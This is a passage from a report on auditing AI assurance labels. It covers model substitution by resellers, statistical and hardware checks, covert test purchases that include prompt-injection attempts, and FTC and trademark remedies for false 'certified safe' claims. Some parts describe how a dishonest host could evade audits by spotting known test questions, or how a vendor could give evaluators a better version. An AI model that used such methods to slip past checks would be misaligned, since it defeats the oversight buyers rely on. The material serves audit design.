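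An AI scheme should change two parts of Energy Star's approach. Energy Star's certification bodies retest products that they certified themselves, so a failure may embarrass the body that finds it and annoy a paying client. An AI scheme owner could draw the random sample itself and send it to a different evaluator. Energy Star also counts a private-label product and the original as one model and does not test both in the same year. That is sensible for identical dishwashers, but Parcel Pal and the original Model M system have different instructions and may have different hosts, so an AI scheme should count them separately.

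Certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023, and the EPA disqualified 74, according to ENERGY STAR (2024). The programme reports this on its website as a compliance rate of 94%. Buyers cannot tell from that figure how many labelled products meet the standard, because the sample included targeted models as well as random picks, and some of the 74 may have failed in an earlier year's tests. If half of the 1,218 models were picked at random, anywhere from none to 12% of that half could have failed, depending on how many of the 74 were in it. An AI scheme should publish separate results for random and targeted tests.

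### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a scheme lists 500 products, of which 20 no longer meet the standard, and tests 50 at random. The chance that all 50 pass is

> (480/500) × (479/499) × … × (431/451) ≈ 0.12

so the scheme has about an 88% chance of catching at least one failing product. On average it will catch two.

The seller of a failing product faces much less risk, because any given product has a 10% chance of being sampled each year. After five years, there is still a 59% chance that nobody has tested it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a label has a problem, but it often misses a particular cheat. Targeted tests help if someone has already noticed something odd.

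### Resellers that did not match the original

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) audited "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known AI models without disclosing how they get it, often in countries where the developer does not sell. The researchers, mostly at CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the services.

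The researchers examined three popular services in depth and tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that supply a named model). They identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions. LLMmap measures how much the answers differ from those of known models and returns the closest model as the best guess.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Chance is unlikely to explain so many, because when the researchers tested the program on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones only 3% of the time.

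Some of the mismatches are still puzzling. On two services, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its accuracy on a difficult maths test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap.

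Zhang and colleagues say that differences in accuracy, speed or safety show that an endpoint diverges from the official service, but don't show why. They treat only a match to a specific other model as evidence of substitution, and they say even a match supports that conclusion without proving it. They make no claim about the sellers' intentions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical licensing test through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, a product that gets most medical questions wrong would pass a check of the model's name, so an evaluator should test the certified properties as well as the model's identity.

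Resale can also make a model look safer. Under one attack that disguises harmful requests by reversing their text, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on Google's service and about 0.67 on the resellers'. An evaluator who tested Gemini through a reseller would have rated Google's model safer than it was.

These figures describe three services that hide their suppliers, so they are not an estimate for ordinary hosting companies. The researchers do not extend them even to the other 14 services. They also noticed that some sellers in the wider market now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. More expensive endpoints were not measurably more accurate, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a link between price and accuracy.

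### When faulty settings look like fraud

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company can host them. In 2025 it complained that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that buyers had no easy way to check (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). It responded with a public test that sends each vendor 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from its own service.

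The test concentrates on tool calls, the messages in which a model asks software to do something, such as look up a parcel. One measure, F1, shows whether the vendor's model calls tools at the right times:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the vendor also made. The second measure is the share of the vendor's calls that follow the required format. Moonshot's service averaged an F1 of 84% when compared with itself over repeated runs of one version of the model, so Moonshot set the acceptable minimum for vendors at 80%.

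Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for that version from 15 November 2025, including these:

| Vendor or software | F1 | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's own service | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 76.00% |
| Together | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Shared software faults explain Together's format score better than the use of a cheaper model does. Volc, Baseten and AtlasCloud all scored within one percentage point of Together on format, and vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that many hosts use to run models, scored 76% and 73%. If fraud were the cause, four companies would have had to commit the same fraud to the same extent.

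An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* supports that explanation. He ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. He found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
- It turned empty messages into stray text, which confused the model.
- It rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

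After repairs, the same model produced 1,007 valid calls. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with an extra component that vLLM lacked. A host can therefore run the right weights and still do worse than the developer, much as a host of Model M would without filter F3.

In 2026 Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It had traced many strange scores to wrong decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks:

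1. A preliminary check confirms that the service enforces the right settings. Vendors must pass it before taking the others.
2. OCRBench takes five minutes and reveals basic faults in handling images.
3. MMMU Pro uses varied images to test how the service prepares them for the model.
4. AIME 2025, a set of maths problems, requires long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from compression that short answers can hide.
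5. A tool-call test uses the two measures from the earlier version.
6. SWE-Bench gives the model complete programming tasks.

A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can fix faults before customers find them, which probably helps buyers more than a low score afterwards.

The test has weaknesses as a way of catching cheats. Moonshot competes with the vendors it ranks, and it has published half of the tool-call questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. To detect deliberate cheating, a scheme owner needs new questions that look like ordinary use, though public tests can still help it find accidental faults.

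### How API-TAIL works

A dishonest host trying to avoid detection might answer only one request in ten with a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues introduced a test for this that needs only ordinary text from the host. They reasoned that an honest host's settings shift all its answers slightly, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are very unlikely under the advertised model.

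A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A "surprising" token here is one with a high surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9.

The test has five steps:

1. **Collect answers.** The auditor sends 200 different prompts and keeps one answer to each.
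2. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model over the answer and calculates

   > z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The auditor scores each of the host's 200 answers by how many standard deviations more surprising its tokens are than the genuine model would expect. A genuine answer should usually score near zero. The scores depend on temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are. Because the auditor does not know which temperature the host uses, it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if the count exceeds a limit set beforehand. To set this limit, the auditor runs the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, levels of compression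 and so on. For each configuration, it finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, and it uses the highest of these counts as the limit.

For long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five answers that stand out. A host that substitutes 10% of 200 answers replaces about 20, and the test flags it if at least six answers stand out.

The allowance for honest settings helps prevent false alarms. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the fifth step, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits that used short answers.

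### What 200 requests can detect

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 hosts that appeared honest and used ordinary settings. They simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from cheaper models, so these results do not include any host caught in the act. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the main results were:

| Advertised model | Length of answers | Main substitute | Chance of detection | Highest false-alarm rate for any honest host |
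|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 6.9% |

The chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. Two earlier tests detected none of the main substitutions when run with the same allowance for honest settings and the same number of requests.

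One audit cost less than $0.16 in access charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. At those rates, a scheme could check which model answers in all 500 products from the earlier example, instead of only a 10% sample. This would cost less than $80 in access charges, plus staff costs, and take up to about 67 hours of GPU time.

The test almost never detected substitution in long answers when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform. The chance of detection stayed at or below 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. This weakness is serious because the previous release is a tempting substitute, and customers are unlikely to notice the change. Short answers worked better, with a 42% chance of detection at 10% substitution and 200 requests. An auditor should therefore test both lengths, even though each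 extra test adds some false alarms.

The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot run the test on a closed model, although the developer can. If Model M is closed, Example Evaluator could run the test with the files it hashed during certification, provided its contract lets it keep a copy.

White-label products pose a different problem because nearly all of them have their own standing instructions. One host in the study added such instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A scheme that holds a product's instructions can include them when it calculates the honest limit. This should help, but the scheme would need to try it on known honest products first.

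A certificate may also be stricter than the test. The researchers treated several kinds of compression as acceptable, but Model M's certificate requires 16-bit weights. For Model M, the auditor should therefore leave compressed versions out of the fifth step, though the test may still not detect compression.

### How often a flag is right

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations if few sellers cheat. Suppose the scheme tests all 1,000 sellers, and 50 of them substitute a cheaper model for 10% of requests.

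With the figures for long Gemma answers, the test flags all 50 cheats, but it also flags about 66 of the 950 honest sellers (6.9%), so only 43% of its 116 flags are right. With the figures for long Qwen answers, it catches only about 35 of the cheats but flags just two honest sellers, so about 95% of its flags are right. A flag is therefore a better basis for an accusation in the Qwen case, even though the test misses more cheats.

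The 43% figure is a worst case because it uses a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the highest among the nine honest Gemma hosts. Their average was 0.9%, and at that rate about 85% of flags would be right. But a scheme's operators do not know in advance which honest sellers will have a high false-alarm rate, and such a seller would keep coming under suspicion year after year.

### A rule for repeat tests

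Each further flag makes cheating more likely. If the tests are independent, the odds that a seller is cheating after *k* flags in a row are

> odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × (chance of detection / false-alarm rate)ᵏ

A scheme could require odds of at least 99 to 1 that a seller is cheating before it accuses them. For long Gemma answers, each flag multiplies the odds by about 14.5. Two flags in a row make cheating 92% likely and three make it more than 99% likely, so the scheme needs three. For long Qwen answers, each flag multiplies the odds by 345, so two are enough.

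Requiring more failed tests before making an accusation lets more cheats escape. A Qwen cheat has a 69% chance of failing each test, so it would fail two in a row only 48% of the time. If the scheme ran three tests and required any two failures, it would catch 77% of such cheats and still wrongly accuse almost nobody.

The formula works only if an honest seller's false alarms are independent. Using new prompts on different days helps, but it does not remove a permanent cause of false alarms, such as unusual instructions. The host that added its own instructions would fail three long-answer tests in a row about 97% of the time. Someone relying only on repeat tests would therefore be very confident that the host was dishonest, when its added instructions had caused the failures.

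Energy Star offers a useful precedent. For products that manufacturers certified by testing several units, ENERGY STAR (2024) has the laboratory obtain four units at once and test one. If that unit misses the requirement by 5% or more, the laboratory tests the other three and applies a statistical test to all four. The manufacturer hears nothing until the laboratory has finished, and then has 20 days to reply. An AI scheme could use this version:

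1. After the first flag, it keeps the result private and repeats the test with new prompts until it has enough flags for odds of 99 to 1.
2. It runs the genuine model with the seller's declared settings and instructions on its own machines. If this honest copy also raises flags, the scheme discards the result and recalculates the limit.
3. It looks for a different kind of evidence, such as a fingerprint that matches a specific substitute or a gap between the requests the seller bought and billed.
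4. It sends the seller the evidence and allows 20 days for a reply.

Even a seller that fails every step may have a software fault it does not know about. The scheme should therefore report that "the product's answers do not match the certified system", which the tests can support, and use the word "fraud" only when there is evidence of intent.

### Hardware attestation

Text tests struggle most with compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that hardware gives the most robust protection against hidden substitution. It works like this:

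1. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor and graphics chip that the host's own staff cannot read or alter.
2. As the system starts, the processor records digests of the software it loads. That software then checks the digest of the model's weights.
3. The processor signs a report of what is running. The report also identifies the key that the protected program uses for encrypted connections.
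4. The customer checks the signature, compares the digests with the published ones and connects with that key. The host can no longer swap the model without changing the report.

The weights can remain secret, but the program that runs them must be open to inspection. For Model M, the customer would compare the report with the digests in the evaluator's signed record.

The slowdown was modest. In a test with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Output fell by 15% when the model handled one request at a time. These figures may not hold for large models spread across many chips.

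The bigger obstacle is that hosts have to adopt the technology, and those that substitute models have good reason not to. Customers also have to trust the chip maker. A scheme could encourage adoption by excusing attested hosts from routine tests of which model they run.

Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area, so the report doesn't cover filter F3 if it runs on another server. The host's report is also not enough for a customer who buys through a vendor. Parcel Pal can check its host's report, but a shop that buys from Parcel Pal connects to Parcel Pal's server, which could send some questions elsewhere. For the shop to rule this out, Parcel Pal would have to run its own software in a protected area too.

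### Vendors that submit a better version

A vendor can also give the evaluator a better product than its customers get. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena later ranked the version that Meta had released for download, it came 32nd.

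Meta had said in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. LMArena replied that Meta should have been clearer about customising the model to appeal to voters, and updated its own policies. As in HireVue's case, the seller disclosed the limit, but the headline result circulated without it.

With a digest of the files LMArena had ranked, anyone could have hashed the files Meta released and quickly seen that they differed. For an online service, the evaluator has to rely on tests through an ordinary customer account. It should repeat them some weeks after launch, because a vendor might offer the better version only while it expects scrutiny.

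### A covert purchase from Parcel Pal

The licence for Parcel Pal, the delivery assistant with derivative certificate EX-0417-D1, permits unannounced tests of its live service. A covert purchase could take four weeks.

A contractor with no known link to the scheme opens a small online shop and buys Parcel Pal's ordinary monthly plan with a company card. The contractor fills the shop with invented customers and orders, because a successful leak test on real records would expose people's data. As a control, the evaluator sets up a copy of the certified configuration on its own machines, including Parcel Pal's instructions and filter F3. It uses this copy to measure how often API-TAIL raises false alarms for the product.

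In weeks one and two, the contractor asks 400 ordinary questions, half needing short answers and half long ones. These come first because nothing about them suggests an audit. They cover subjects such as returns and packaging. They avoid names and addresses because filter F3 would edit the replies and make them look odd. The contractor varies the wording to avoid stored answers and sends some questions at busy times, when the host's software is most likely to switch to a cheaper model.

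**In weeks three and four**, the contractor tries to extract personal data and inject hostile instructions, using only the invented records. It sends the same attacks to the control. The attacks may alert Parcel Pal or its host, so the contractor repeats the identity test at the end. If the product matches Model M only after the attacks begin, someone may have noticed the audit.

The pass marks need some thought. To earn its certificate, Parcel Pal had to show that it was below the scheme's limits. To fail the product now, the scheme should have to show that it is above them. With 95% confidence in each direction, the results mean the following:

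| Test | Clear pass | Clear failure | Test further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data leaks: 600 attempts, limit 0.5% | 0 leaks | 7 or more | 1 to 6 |
| Prompt injection: 1,500 attempts, limit 2% | 20 or fewer successes | 40 or more | 21 to 39 |

The scheme should tell Parcel Pal about any leak once the audit ends, even if the total does not count as a failure. If the control fails too, perhaps because attackers have invented a better method since June, the problem lies with the original certificate, and the scheme should not blame Parcel Pal.

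As evidence, the contractor saves every question and answer, the time of each, the invoices, and dated screenshots of the badge. It hashes each day's records and has an outside service time-stamp the hash, so nobody can plausibly claim the scheme edited the records later.

It would be harder to test the recruitment vendor's product through a covert purchase. The vendor has not signed a licence, so its terms of service may forbid attacks on the product. The scheme also does not know the assistant's instructions, so a flag from API-TAIL would prove little. But the scheme can challenge the claim "independently certified safe" without knowing which model the assistant uses.

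## Acting against false and misleading claims

The scheme owner can challenge "independently certified safe" as soon as somebody spots it, but a badly handled first day can spoil everything that follows. The vendor can delete the slogan in a minute, after which the scheme may struggle to prove that it ever appeared. And if the scheme announces that the vendor is a fraud, it may have to defend a lawsuit of its own. It should work through these steps in order:

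| Step | Who can take it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Anyone who sees the claim | The vendor edits the page first, or the screenshot shows no date or address |
| 2. Classify the misuse | The scheme owner, with the evaluator's help | The scheme treats an honest mistake as forgery |
| 3. Ask for a correction by a deadline | The scheme owner, the evaluator, a competitor, or a supplier with a contract | The vendor fixes its home page and leaves the slogan in its brochures |
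| 4. Change the register status | Only the scheme owner | The scheme suspends a company that did nothing wrong |
| 5. Publish a correction | The scheme owner or evaluator, and the seller if its licence requires it | The seller sues for defamation |
| 6. Complain or sue | Anyone can complain to a regulator, but fewer people can sue | The case takes years, or the seller attacks the scheme's mark in return |

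### From evidence to correction

Evidence of a false or misleading claim should include a copy of the whole web page, showing its address and the time it was captured, plus any brochure, order form or email that repeats the claim. A copy in an independent web archive is harder to dispute than a screenshot. If a buyer relied on the claim, the assurance scheme should ask for a short written statement while the buyer still remembers the purchase.

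The scheme then decides which kind of misuse it has found. An expired badge in a website footer is probably an oversight, and a friendly e-mail will usually fix it. A copied badge is a matter for a trademark lawyer. The recruitment vendor's slogan is harder to classify because it names no certifier. The vendor might hold a certificate from another organisation that the scheme has never heard of, so the first letter should ask:

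> Your website describes your recruitment assistant as "independently certified safe". Please tell us by 14 December which organisation certified it, for what use and under what certificate number. Certificate EX-0417 does not cover your product. If you are relying on that certificate, please remove the claim by the same date and send a correction to the customers who received it.

A week is enough to correct a web page, though the vendor may need longer to recall printed brochures. The scheme should act promptly once the deadline passes, because if it later asks a US court for an urgent order, the judge may take months of silence as a sign that the harm was not urgent. It should also write only to the vendor at first, because a letter accusing the vendor counts as publication under defamation law if it also goes to the vendor's web host. In the UK, a marketplace or reseller that receives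 an unjustified threat of trademark litigation can sometimes sue the sender.

The fourth step depends on whether the seller has a certificate. If Parcel Pal put its badge on an untested product and ignored the deadline, the scheme could suspend EX-0417-D1. The recruitment vendor has no entry to suspend. Suspending Model M's own certificate would give buyers a false warning about a system that still meets the standard. The scheme can instead add a notice to the entry for EX-0417, which also serves as the public correction:

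> On 7 December 2026 the vendor's website described its recruitment assistant as "independently certified safe". Example Scheme has not certified this product. Certificate EX-0417 covers a customer-service system and excludes recruitment.

The scheme can prove every sentence of that notice from its own files and the saved page. Adding the word "fraud" would tell buyers little more, and the scheme would have to defend a claim about the vendor's intent. The legal risk varies by country. In the US, a company that sues over such a notice generally has to prove that the notice is false. In England, the publisher has to prove that it is substantially true, but the company must first show that it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend, so a small scheme should carry insurance and offer to print the vendor's reply beside the notice.

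A more common failure is that nobody challenges the claim. An evaluator that confronts a client may lose next year's fee, and its contract may forbid it to discuss the work. A clause that permits corrections can lift the confidentiality restriction, but the evaluator could still lose the fee, so the scheme owner should handle the complaint itself. It also helps if deadlines start automatically when a complaint arrives, and if the scheme publishes the number of complaints and the outcome of each, so that any favoritism toward its largest customers is visible.

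### Deception under the FTC Act

If the vendor ignores the letter, the scheme can complain to the Federal Trade Commission. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decision to buy. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that the rule also covers implied claims, such as a product name that suggests an ability the product lacks, and that a small-print disclaimer may not be enough to correct them.

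Sellers are responsible for ambiguity in their claims. IntelliVision advertised face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias" but did not define "bias". In a statement printed with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, declined to decide what the word means for software, since people dispute it. But he said that because IntelliVision had chosen the word without defining it, the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

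"Safe" is at least as vague as "bias". An employer could reasonably take "certified safe" to mean that the assistant keeps CVs private, treats men and women alike or complies with employment law. On Ferguson's reasoning, the vendor would need evidence for all three.

Selling to companies rather than consumers is no defence. Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that many of the FTC's most recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involve those made to other businesses, and that the same standards apply however sophisticated the buyer is.

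### What the FTC says about seals

The FTC's most detailed advice on seals is in its Green Guides, which explain how it applies Section 5 to environmental claims. The guides are not binding law and do not mention AI, but most of the reasoning applies to AI too. Under the section on seals, *Certifications and seals of approval* in the eCFR, it is deceptive to misrepresent, even by implication, that an independent third party has certified a product. A seller with a genuine certificate must still have evidence for whatever the seal leads buyers to believe.

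Several of the guides' examples also apply to AI. In one, a lighting manufacturer's advertisement shows the logo of an association it belongs to. The advertisement is deceptive because buyers will think the association tested the lights. An AI vendor that joins a safety association and displays its logo would create the same impression. In another example, outsiders hold most of the seats on a certifier's board, but industry members can veto changes to the standard, so sellers cannot describe the seal as independent. An AI scheme that let model developers veto new tests would have the same problem. However, a seller that pays a reasonable fee for certification does not have to disclose the fee, because buyers expect certification to cost money.

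The guides mainly require a seal to state its basis. The FTC's *Green Certification Examples* illustrates this with two versions of an invented seal. "EarthSmart" on its own suggests that a product is good for the environment in every way, while "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage" limits the claim to what the certifier checked. This supports naming the tested properties on an AI badge.

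In September 2015, FTC staff sent warning letters about unclear seals to five certifiers and 32 businesses displaying the seals, according to *"Green" Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015). In the FTC letter to certifiers, staff objected that the logo did not give the basis for certification and that the certifier's website did not appear to tell companies to add an explanation. They also doubted that making the logo clickable would be enough, because people might take it for "just another graphic on the page". A badge that links to a register is therefore still a risk without an explanation beside it. Staff had not decided whether any certifier had broken the law, but they asked each one what it was doing to make its users comply. A scheme owner that logs its letters and the resulting corrections could easily answer that question.

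### Who pays when a supplier writes the slogan

The recruitment vendor may have copied its slogan from its host's sales page. A 2026 case suggests that copying it would not excuse the vendor and could also implicate the host.

In 2023 a small marketing firm called MindSift sold a white-label service named Active Listening to Cox Media Group, a large media company, which resold it to small businesses. The service supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near phones and smart speakers and find people who were ready to buy. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox's customers were getting e-mail lists from data brokers, at a large markup.

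According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift supplied much of Cox's sales talk, including the line "Where do you want us to listen?" and draft replies to sceptical customers. The FTC therefore charged MindSift with a second offence, providing the "means and instrumentalities" for Cox to deceive its customers. It brought the same charge against 1010 Digital Works, MindSift's partner in the venture. FTC (2026) announced final orders in August, with payments totalling $930,000. Cox, whose name was on the product, owed $880,000 of this and the two suppliers owed $25,000 each, according to an earlier FTC release.

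Supplier liability has limits. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, because customers could use them to write fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency set aside the resulting order on 22 December 2025, after concluding that the conduct it had alleged did not break the law. Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* quotes the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, who rejected condemning a tool "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

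Together, the two cases suggest that a host that gives vendors the words "certified safe" is exposed to liability, but a developer that publishes an accurate certificate is not, even if a stranger later misuses it. A scheme owner could also be exposed if it gave certified companies a marketing pack with an exaggerated headline.

The vendor's best protection is to ask for the test report before copying anything. In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) warn that a customer should not automatically treat a supplier's marketing as evidence for its own claims. They recommend recording the proof, the limits, the person responsible and the date of the last review for each claim.

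### IntelliVision

The IntelliVision case is a useful guide to resale because other companies built IntelliVision's software into their own products. IntelliVision sold face recognition software to equipment makers and system integrators. Its parent, Nice North America, used the software in a home security system and a smart-home touch panel, which people could unlock with their faces.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company advertised its software from late 2018 to early 2024 as free of gender and racial bias. It told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photograph could not fool it.

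NIST, the US standards institute, had tested algorithms that IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and had published the results. Error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, IntelliVision ranked outside the top 100 on the false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to match two images of the same person. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that the company ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test. The FTC also alleged that the millions of faces came from about 100,000 people, whose pictures IntelliVision had altered to make more.

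The FTC could make much of its case by comparing IntelliVision's advertisements with NIST's public table of results, just as anyone can check an AI label against a register. But publishing the results did not stop the claims. IntelliVision kept making them for years after it first submitted software for testing, and a homeowner buying a touch panel had no reason to look up who supplied its face recognition.

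The FTC finalised the order in mid-January 2025, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) reports. The commissioners voted 5–0, and nobody had submitted a public comment, according to the FTC. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The text of the FTC order, which lasts 20 years, requires the following:

- IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fakes.
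- It may make claims on those subjects only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must do the tests objectively, with methods that experts generally accept.
- It must record how it tested, including the dates, results, number of people and source of the images, and must keep any evidence that contradicts the claim.
- It must keep a copy of every relevant advertisement, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on it.

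Violating the order could cost IntelliVision up to $51,744 per violation under the rates at the time, according to the FTC. The order includes no payment for the original conduct, and it doesn't require the company to notify equipment makers that had already bought the software, so they could keep repeating the old claims in their brochures. For this reason, a scheme owner's correction clause should cover resellers.

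### The FTC's record on AI claims

The FTC launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases and continued to bring such cases after the change of administration. Troutman counted 13 actions over exaggerated AI claims by August 2026, and Fleischaker wrote of more than a dozen in 2025 alone, while DLA Piper (2026) counted only three between April 2025 and February 2026. The lawyers probably disagree about which cases are really about AI, since several concern money-making schemes that used AI as a selling point. Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* lists settlements with DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI up to October 2026.

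Workado's case most resembles the use of a label beyond its scope. The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found about 53% accuracy, Lustigman and Greenbaum report. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing but sold it for general use, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Unlike IntelliVision, Workado had to notify affected customers of the settlement. It must also file compliance reports for four years.

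Data protection offers better precedents than these cases, none of which was about a borrowed assurance label. The FTC has taken action against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield or an earlier programme for transferring data from Europe to the US. Many of them had let a valid certification lapse.

The FTC may be turning its attention to developers. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which undisclosed changes to an AI system's output could count as deception, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). The proposal is aimed at changes that developers make to comply with state AI laws, but the same reasoning might apply to a host that quietly removes a filter. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed the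 two developers in October. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse anyone of an offence.

Even by the highest count, the FTC brings about one case a month, so it is unlikely to act on a scheme owner's complaint about one recruitment product. A complaint is still worth filing because it takes little effort and may help to establish a pattern.

### Suits by competitors

A rival can move faster by suing under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, which covers false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. According to Troutman, the rival has to show that the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience, that it mattered to buyers, that the seller put it into interstate commerce, and that the rival has suffered harm or probably will.

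The cost depends heavily on whether the claim is literally false. If it is, the court can presume it deceived people. If it is only misleading, the rival generally has to prove what buyers understood, usually with a survey. In a simple survey, one group sees the claim and another sees a plainer version. Suppose 46% of hiring managers who see the vendor's claim think someone has tested the assistant for recruitment, compared with 14% of those who see only the model's name. The difference of 32 percentage points is attributed to the claim. Courts have often accepted differences of around 20 points.

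A rival that wins its lawsuit can recover damages or the seller's profits, and sometimes its own legal fees. The most useful remedy is a preliminary injunction, which orders the seller to stop the advertising before the trial. Another recruitment company would be best placed to sue the recruitment vendor if it paid for a real evaluation and is losing customers to the vendor, which did not pay for one.

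The scheme owner would struggle to show that the slogan "independently certified safe" harmed its business if the advertisement did not include the scheme's name or badge. Another part of section 43(a) covers confusion about sponsorship or approval and protects unregistered names as well as registered marks, but the slogan does not mention the scheme. The scheme owner has a much better case if the vendor uses the badge, although the vendor may respond by trying to cancel the mark.

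Misled buyers cannot sue under section 43(a). They can rely on their contract, and consumers can also use state law. In May 2026, for example, Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who said it had advertised AI features before they were available. A claim that appears in only one tender document may fall outside section 43(a), because courts usually require advertising to reach a wider part of the market.

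The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews national advertising, offers a cheaper route. Its recommendations have no legal force, though it can refer companies that ignore them to the FTC. Lustigman and Greenbaum describe its review of a baby monitor advertised as "AI-powered". The monitor contained an AI chip, so that claim could stand, but the division recommended dropping any suggestion that the product could ensure an infant's safety. The recruitment vendor has done much the same thing by using a true statement about a component to support a promise about the whole product.

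### Trust marks in the EU and UK

EU law makes clear-cut cases easier to pursue by banning some claims outright. Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone. One is displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. Another is claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, or making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval. The ban on claims that breach the terms of an approval matters for resale because it can apply to a company that holds a real certificate but uses it for an altered product.

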